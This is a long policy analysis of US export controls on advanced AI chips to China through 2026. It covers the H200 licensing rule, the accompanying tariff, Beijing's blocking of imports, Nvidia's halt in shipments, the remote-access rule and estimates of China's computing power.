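Smuggling alone would cut the US advantage in new computing power to between 11 and 12 if 4 percent of American chips reached China. If Nvidia sold China about a quarter of its planned output, matching China's share of its revenue before the 2022 controls, the advantage would be about 4. If every American chip company sold comparable chips freely, China could gain slightly more new computing power than the US. The forecast covers one year's production and excludes chips already in use, and its figure for China comes mostly from modelling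 factory capacity.

Huang personally urged Trump to allow Blackwell sales, according to The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China*, and Trump planned to raise the request with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Trump's advisers talked him out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told him the sales would strengthen Chinese data centres and threaten national security. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also objected, as did Lutnick, who in July had defended selling the H20. Lutnick's two positions are compatible, because he had wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and the B30A was far more than one step ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

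The US was also preparing other concessions in exchange for rare-earth magnets, which may have made it easier to leave the chips out. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell approvals, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). Soon after the two governments announced a one-year trade truce on 1 November, he said on *60 Minutes* that only the United States would get the most advanced chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). The White House then decided to bar the B30A, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

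### From the B30A to the H200

On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*). Buyers would need American approval, and the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips, so the decision was consistent with what Trump had said on *60 Minutes*.

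The H200, a Hopper chip, was not much weaker than the B30A, the newer Blackwell chip Trump had refused. Its 16-bit speed is about four-fifths of the B30A's, and its memory bandwidth is 20 percent higher. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before the announcement, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters that match American ones for about 50 percent more money. For many kinds of inference, the two generations cost about the same, because the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the Blackwell B300. Eighteen of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

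The 50 percent figure assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers. A B300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the H200 and other Hopper chips do not support 4-bit calculation. In December 2025, no leading company was known to train large models with 4-bit numbers. If companies learn to do so, an H200 cluster will cost several times as much as a Blackwell cluster that does the same work.

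### The January rule, clause by clause

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a license for the H200, but BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the exporter certified that a list of conditions was met.

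To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and anything weaker. The bandwidth limit counts all the memory the chip reads directly, so a designer cannot get under it by moving some of the memory out of the chip's package. The chip must also have already been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule, which excludes models made only for China, such as the B30A.

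Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. An Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou could therefore qualify for H200s, but one in Malaysia could not. This partly addresses McGuire's concern that H200 sales would let Chinese cloud companies build data centres around the world, though H200s used in China could still free Chinese-made chips for use abroad.

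Exporters must show that their Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order for any of their advanced chips. They must also show that the orders will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Both requirements cover only chips for use in the US, so an American company's data centre in Japan gets no priority.

Then there is a cap on volume. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product that the seller has shipped for use in the US since launch. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated what this allows. It assumed that Nvidia had sold roughly 2.1 million H200s and that three-quarters of them stood in the US:

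2,100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 787,500.

Nvidia does not publish these figures, so the estimate relies on a guess that half of all H100 and H200 sales were H200s. Allowing for that uncertainty, the think tank put the cap at about a million chips at most. AMD's allowance was about 30,000. The cap rises as American customers buy more of the chips, but they had mostly switched to Blackwells, so it would not rise much.

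The longest part of the rule sets conditions on buyers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no blacklisted company will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, the renter may not pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the remote-access conditions a significant departure, because BIS had long held that remote access to chips is not in itself an export.

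Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, but it has little ability to inspect a data centre in China. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argued that without technical means such as location checks, nobody can confirm where the chips end up. It added that H200s could help the military even if they went only to commercial companies, because those companies would need fewer of the other chips available in China, leaving more for the armed forces.

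Finally, samples from every shipment must be tested in the US by an independent laboratory that has its headquarters there and no stake in the sale. BIS said in the press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule asks the laboratory only to confirm the chip's specifications, such as its TPP and memory bandwidth. The test would catch an exporter who shipped something better than an H200, but it would not reveal what a customer did with the chip.

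### A tariff in place of a fee

Because of the ban on licence fees, the administration needed another way to collect its quarter of the revenue. On 14 January, the day before the export rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow group of chips. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis noted that Trump linked the tariff to the promised 25 percent share.

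The US import tariff applies to H200s bound for China because of two clauses in the export rule. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they would not ordinarily pass through the US on their way to China. But the rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it requires the laboratory test to take place there. Every H200 for China must therefore enter the US, where the importer pays the duty, before it is exported. Chips imported for American data centres, startups, research, consumer products or public agencies are exempt, according to Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026) and Morgan Lewis. Most of the chips still subject to the duty are therefore in transit to other countries.

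The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent payment on H20s. A published proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes it under a law about imports. The importer owes the tariff whether or not BIS grants a licence, so the government can say it isn't charging for the licence.

The duty is harder to defend against the constitutional ban on taxing exports. It is formally an import duty, but it applies only to goods that are then exported. The government could argue that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan were not exported from a state, but H200s that pass through an American laboratory plainly are.

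White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists the two narrow ranges of chip specifications that the tariff covers. The first, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, includes the H200. The second, a TPP of about 21,000, includes the MI325X. The H100 and H20 fall below the export rule's ceiling but outside both tariff ranges, so a company that got a licence for them would not owe the 25 percent.

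Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay about $27,000 for an H200. If that were also the declared import value, the duty would be $6,750 a chip, or about $5.3 billion on the estimated cap of 787,500 chips.

### Forecasts of the effect on China

One reason for the December decision was a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor and that this would make the controls pointless. McGuire tested this belief using Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps for future chips. He compared the best chip each company offered or planned, then multiplied each chip's TPP by the number of those chips the company was likely to make.

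McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 had lower total processing performance than the 910C it was already selling. Its first planned chip better than the H200 was the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, twice McGuire's middle estimate, those chips would have about 4 percent of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia made that year. Both companies' actual output was uncertain, and McGuire relied on advertised speeds, which probably overstates Huawei's relative performance.

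He then supposed that Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. That would give China more computing power in one year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000, which would give it nearly three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus site.

The January rule allows at most a third of that number. A million H200s would give each of the four companies 250,000, a little less than one Colossus. They would still add more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output, which on McGuire's middle estimate would be a million chips, none with more than 0.76 of an H200's speed. Before the rule came out, Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number sold mattered most, and that selling a few hundred thousand H200s was a different policy from selling several million. BIS chose something in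 between. By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million.

The Institute for Progress reran its forecast for 2026 with the H200 in place of the B30A. It assumed that China would spend the same amount but get 70 percent as much computing power, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies.

| Exports to China in 2026 | US advantage in computing power made that year |
|---|---|
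| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 8-bit calculation | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 4-bit calculation on Blackwells | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The range in each row for unlimited sales reflects how many chips China would buy. The US did not adopt unlimited sales, and the cap would have left the American advantage larger. Chinese demand is also the only limit on purchases in the forecast. In December Beijing had not restricted the H200, and the think tank expected Chinese companies to buy it eagerly.

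Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, before the decision, the most powerful chip available in the US, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best Nvidia chip that China could buy, the H20. They found that allowing sales of the H200 cut this to 3.54 times. The 2022 rule would have left the same gap, because it allowed the H800, which has the same TPP as the H200.

Both ratios use the B300's 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the B300 is about 17 times as fast as the H20 and 2.5 times as fast as the H200. The B300's advantage in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57 times, so a Chinese company could get twice as much calculation speed for the same money. None of these ratios depends on how many chips China receives, so the national gap could be almost any size even with a chip-level gap of 3.54 times.

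### Whether exports take chips from American buyers

BIS required proof that sales to China would not reduce American supply but did not say how it would judge the proof. In a March 2026 report, the Institute for Progress proposed a method that treats chips already in stock separately from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

For chips in stock, the test is whether any American customer would buy them at the price offered to China. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and it held about 700,000 unsold H200s. Yet H200s already in data centres were fully used, and the median price of renting one had risen over 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. The offer of $27,000 was below online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, but large American buyers negotiate undisclosed discounts. The think tank found only weak evidence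 of harm to American buyers, and it listed the price and order data that BIS should demand.

Exports of newly made chips take capacity from American buyers only if Chinese and American orders need the same manufacturing inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have used it. The H200 and the newest chips both need TSMC's advanced production lines, HBM and the packaging that joins memory to processor. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced lines was about three times what it could supply. All three large HBM makers had sold out for 2026. In March 2026 Nvidia moved capacity from H200s to its next generation, Rubin, for which American companies had orders waiting.

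The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same type of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. The think tank calculates that those B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. Each H200 made for China would therefore deprive American buyers of more computing power than China gained.

This is an upper limit. It assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks, and it does not apply to H200s that Nvidia had already built. If China bought a million H200s and 700,000 came from stock, the other 300,000 would displace up to 225,000 B200s, or about 3 percent of the American production that the think tank expected for 2026.

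The CNAS report also found that chips were scarce. By its account, they had replaced electricity as the main limit on new AI data centres in 2026, and TSMC needs two to four years or more to build a factory. Memory makers had cut investment in 2023 and 2024 after losing money, and making HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. CNAS doubted that any exporter could credibly certify that sales to China would not harm American customers. If BIS enforced that condition strictly, it could probably license little beyond the existing stock.

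CNAS said that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. That is true of new production while factories are at full capacity, but it is much less clear for the 700,000 H200s that American customers had not bought.

### The administration's case

In the January press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the rule, saying that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump's reasons, as ArentFox Schiff quoted them, were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

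Kessler's remark about technology has some merit. BIS had barely changed its main threshold since 2022. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and Nvidia expected to ship Rubin, two generations newer, in late 2026. Each month of delay made the H200 a smaller concession. The Institute for Progress found that developers had used each recent chip generation to train leading models for about four years. For Hopper chips such as the H200, that period would last until the end of 2026, which means the US approved the chip while it was still useful for training leading models.

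His point about the American technology ecosystem is the dependence argument that Lutnick and Huang had made for the H20. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner that opposed the sales attributed this argument to their supporters, along with the claim that Chinese chips were already as good as American ones. The two do not fit together well, because Chinese companies would have little reason to stay dependent on Nvidia if Huawei's chips were equal to Nvidia's. If Huawei's chips are as far behind as McGuire calculated, the sales give China chips it cannot make itself.

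In the rule, BIS wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap does this for the H200 because it limits China to half as many as the US has, and American companies also have Blackwell chips. Someone who shares Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead will see every H200 in China as a loss, but someone who only wants the US to stay ahead can accept several hundred thousand of them.

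Supporters of sales could also draw on Del Sozzo and colleagues, who doubted that any gap created by export controls would last. Their example is Britain, which tried and failed to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. They thought investing in research was a better way to keep a lead. But they also expected the H200 to increase China's ability to build and run large models in the meantime, and this near-term effect matters most to people who think the next few years will be decisive.

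### Congress and the first approvals

Members of both parties wanted stricter limits than the rule imposed. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Supporters promoted it during the B30A debate. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a LessWrong post, quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute calling the act a way to send American chips to American companies. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

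The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power to review and block licences for advanced chips, much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule took effect, and it was still a proposal in late March.

The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report suspected diversions. The same House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in May CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it. Location checks would make the H200 rule's conditions on buyers much easier to enforce. They would also give Beijing stronger grounds for the complaint it made about the H20, that Washington could track the chips.

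According to the Institute for Progress, the rule's supply condition has the same aim of putting American buyers first. But BIS relies on the exporter's own certification, and a later administration can change the rule without a vote in Congress.

By May 2026 the US had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers of the H200, though deliveries also needed Beijing's consent. If ten companies shared the estimated cap of 787,500 chips equally, each would receive about 79,000, less than a third of the number in Colossus in late 2025.

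## Stalled H200 deliveries and new US restrictions, January to December 2026

By November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, roughly an eighth of an equal share of the US cap. US licensing was no longer the main obstacle, because in January the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Beijing held up the imports, much as it had with the H20, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping.

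### From the first orders to the Hong Kong stockpile

Nvidia told Chinese customers in December 2025 that it planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year holiday and open orders for newly made chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Customers wanted far more chips than that. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, according to a press report cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. An eight-chip H200 module would cost about 1.5 million yuan, a quarter more than the H20 version, and deliver roughly six times the performance.

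Beijing had not approved any of this. Reuters reported that Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December, and that one proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. In January customs officers blocked H200s at the border, and officials issued guidance discouraging companies from buying them. In July Kessler, the head of BIS, still described exports as minimal.

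By then Beijing had started to ration the chips. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November Reuters report published by CNA. The total might be fewer than 200,000, about a quarter of the estimated American cap, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for running models.

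This division of work fits DeepSeek's experience in 2025, when it ran its models on Huawei chips but failed to train on them. It also means Beijing was steering the few H200s it let in towards training, the use that American officials had most wanted to hinder.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. Others said that small quantities had reached buyers through intermediaries and indirect routes. In mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s had risen to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which they could not import legally. These prices suggest that Beijing's limits, not weak demand, kept the H200s out.

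Companies also looked for substitutes among weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Orders for the H20 and H200 had not always led to deliveries, and a year earlier Beijing had told some of the same companies to cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

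### Do the figures fit together?

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth far more:

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion.

That is almost seven times the reported sales. The $2.4 billion also covers all licensed Hopper-generation products (Financial Express, 2026), and Nvidia did not say how much of it came from the H200. If all of it did, Nvidia would have sold about 89,000 H200 chips.

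| Quantity | H200s | Value at $27,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported in December 2025 | more than 2 million | more than $54 billion |
| Nvidia's stock in December 2025 | about 700,000 | $18.9 billion |
| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 | less than $5.4 billion |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| Licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October | at most 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
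| Delivery to one large company | about 10,000 | $270 million |

The sales figure is roughly consistent with the reported deliveries. Nine companies receiving 10,000 chips each would account for it, and the US had approved ten buyers. "Several" companies may mean fewer than nine, but the sales figure could also include smaller deliveries and other Hopper products.

The stock in Hong Kong is harder to explain. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so the chips would be missing from Nvidia's revenue if Nvidia still owned them. According to ServerNews, about 100,000 of the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock in December 2025 were parts of a combined product, the GH200, which leaves 600,000 ordinary ones. This makes it more plausible that Nvidia still owned the chips in Hong Kong, and it may have moved much of its old stock there and waited.

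There are two reasons to doubt the figure of 600,000 chips. Every H200 licensed for China has to pass through the United States, where the importer owes the 25 percent tariff. On $16.2 billion of chips, that is about $4 billion, a large sum to pay before Beijing had agreed to let the chips in. The figure also comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not comment on it. Nvidia may instead have sold many of the chips in earlier quarters, but that is hard to reconcile with Kessler's description of exports as minimal in July.

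Both numbers can therefore be right if most of the stockpile was unsold. Either way, the chips in Hong Kong had not given mainland developers any computing power. American regulators would count them differently because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason. The company left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

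Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. Press reports since late October had linked him to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American authorities are investigating allegations that Alice Huang helped Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and Beijing denies trying to spy on Jensen Huang.

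His departure mattered for export policy mainly because he had been the most prominent advocate of sales to China. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the approval of the H200 as a sign of his strong personal relationship with Trump. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", and the board set up a committee on national security and export controls.

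The halt looks like an attempt to reassure American regulators, as Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, interpreted it. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. Licensed sales to China were only about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, so it gave up little, and if hundreds of thousands of its chips were already stuck in Hong Kong, sending more would have been pointless.

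Nvidia's decision did not change US law, so BIS could still license H200s case by case and AMD could still apply to sell its MI325X. On 16 November, the day before Nvidia's announcement, Trump defended sales of chips below the most advanced level, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

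The halt's effect on the chips in Hong Kong is unclear. If customers or distributors already owned them, the chips needed only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia still owned them, they might stay out even if Beijing gave permission.

### Chips that Chinese companies used abroad

Few H200s entered China, but Chinese companies could use better chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Local companies bought Blackwells and rented them to Chinese customers.

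On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever the buyer is located. Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that the bureau presented this as a clarification of a requirement in force since 2023. A Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could still rent chips from a Singaporean company that owned them.

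The Commerce Department had been preparing a rule on renting AI chips remotely for some time, so the scandal at Nvidia probably affected the rule's timing more than the decision to write it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing the rule and that it might help the department answer critics of its inaction on Megaspeed. Nvidia had lobbied against such a rule. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure capacity in foreign data centres before it arrived.

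BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its press release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

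### The limit of 12 million TPP

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The National Law Review counts an H100 or H200 as 15,832 TPP, slightly more than its 16-bit speed gives, so in these chips the limit is

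12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

Passing the limit takes fewer of the newer chips because each has a higher TPP. The B300's TPP is 54,000 based on its 4-bit speed, compared with 40,000 based on its 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Legal TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

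Nvidia sells B300s in cabinets of 72, so four cabinets are enough to need a licence. The diffusion rule would have let a buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. But that rule counted the chips a buyer received, while the new one counts the computing power that Chinese customers can use, even if the data centre has many other tenants.

At peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could train a leading model below the limit. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres without any of them needing a licence. It could then run a finished model separately at each site. Training one large model, however, requires the sites to exchange data constantly, and the rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as one. The limit should therefore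 hinder training more than inference.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may also be necessary when the renter is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Exporters must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to share these checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about any forbidden use.

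The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that requires a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

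### What the rule leaves open

BIS will review applications case by case, so it can approve a Chinese tenant. The rule also exempts data centres that give Chinese companies computing power only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could presumably use this exemption for TikTok's recommendations, but a cluster also used to generate text or video would not qualify.

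The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent them without a licence under this rule. American officials can monitor a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Johor. That may justify the different treatment if the concern is smuggling, but it is a weaker justification if the concern is that Chinese developers will train better models.

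The treatment of the H200 is also odd. BIS may license tens of thousands of H200s for an Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou, but a company now needs a licence to rent Alibaba 800 of the same chips in Malaysia. An official could defend this on the grounds that chips in Hangzhou count towards a national cap, while rented ones had no limit. Most of the concern about foreign data centres was also about Blackwells, which China cannot buy.

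### Licences for five countries and the Emirates

The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS said chips sent to these countries were more likely than usual to reach prohibited buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An early press account also listed Norway and South Africa, but the published rule did not.

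American companies are exempt in these five countries. An exporter can still send chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia if it reports the product, quantity, TPP and end users to BIS every month (The National Law Review, 2026). But the 12 million TPP limit still applies to the American company, so it cannot rent freely to Chinese customers. As under the diffusion rule, American cloud companies gain an advantage over local ones, which must now apply for each purchase.

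Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the places with a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions involving only companies BIS has already approved. Chips for the Gulf had needed licences since 2023, and BIS had listed approved Emirati buyers by August 2026, so the change seems to be in the terms of the exception. A sale to an approved Emirati buyer could still need a licence if another party to it was not approved.

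BIS also restricted the manufacture of chips that Chinese companies design. Foreign factories now need a licence to supply certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approval. Companies from Taiwan and listed allied countries can qualify as authorised designers, but Israeli companies cannot, so Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for those that had not already won approval.

The same document repealed the diffusion rule, eighteen months after BIS had announced that it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the country groups, the control on model weights and the exemption for small orders from the regulations. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The net result for Malaysia or Thailand was stricter controls than those in effect since May 2025.

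### Whether BIS can regulate renting

BIS had previously held that renting out computing power is not an export because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such access, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questioned whether BIS had the authority for everything in the rule.

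The government's position is stronger for chips that have not yet left the seller. American export law has long allowed BIS to refuse an export because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and the 2022 rules on Chinese supercomputers worked this way. The government's position is weaker when a data centre that already has its chips signs a new tenant. No chips move in that case, and there is a "transfer" only because BIS defines the change of use as one.

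Since 2023, BIS had required licences for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now said that this had always included foreign data centres where a Chinese company rented more than half the computing power, and it urged companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Companies had built such data centres for three years, believing that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster called the assertions about earlier projects contestable. A court might well agree, but a data centre that depends on further American chips has reason to settle with BIS instead of suing it.

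### Shenzhen and the road to Miami

In the week of the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the matter. Its most powerful option was to restore the controls on rare earths that it had relaxed under the trade truce. It had also suspended, until late November, a ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

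Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes a very warm meeting that settled little. China called the talks constructive and promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. Its account of the meeting included no change to the new rule, no decision on H200 imports and no agreement on what Nvidia could sell. Trump appeared willing to keep the most sophisticated chips from China while letting American companies go on selling less advanced products. He also made light of the spying allegations.

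Analysts in the same report disagreed about what friendliness could achieve. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as its best hope of preventing more. On that view, restoring the rare-earth controls would be a mistake because it would strengthen the officials who wanted tighter rules. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubted any summit could change Washington's choice to compete with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the curbs, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

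The two leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, before the 10 January 2027 deadline for extending the truce. A new Congress would take office that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, and data centres with Chinese customers must obtain their licences by mid-February.

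## How much computing power China had by late 2026

Chinese developers can get compute from four sources: legally bought foreign chips, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips rented in other countries. No government publishes a total that covers all four. The most complete public estimate, by ChinaTalk, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It covers the period up to roughly the end of 2025, before any H200s arrived.

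| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Makers' reports and advertised speeds |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases, press reports, simulation |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known projects, tenders, simulation |

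Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. H20s make up nearly half of them, about 224,000 H100-equivalents, and H800s another 116,000. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to China.

The figure for Chinese-made chips is based on advertised speeds. If a Huawei 910C delivers only 60 percent of an H100's performance, as in DeepSeek's test, the 650,000 sold would equal 390,000 H100s instead of about 500,000.

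ChinaTalk's second calculation works backwards from demand. It estimates that running all of China's AI services would take about 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Real chips sit idle much of the time, so the calculation raises this to about 431,000, then adds 128,000 for training. It also assumes that only 20 percent of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. At 10 percent it would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

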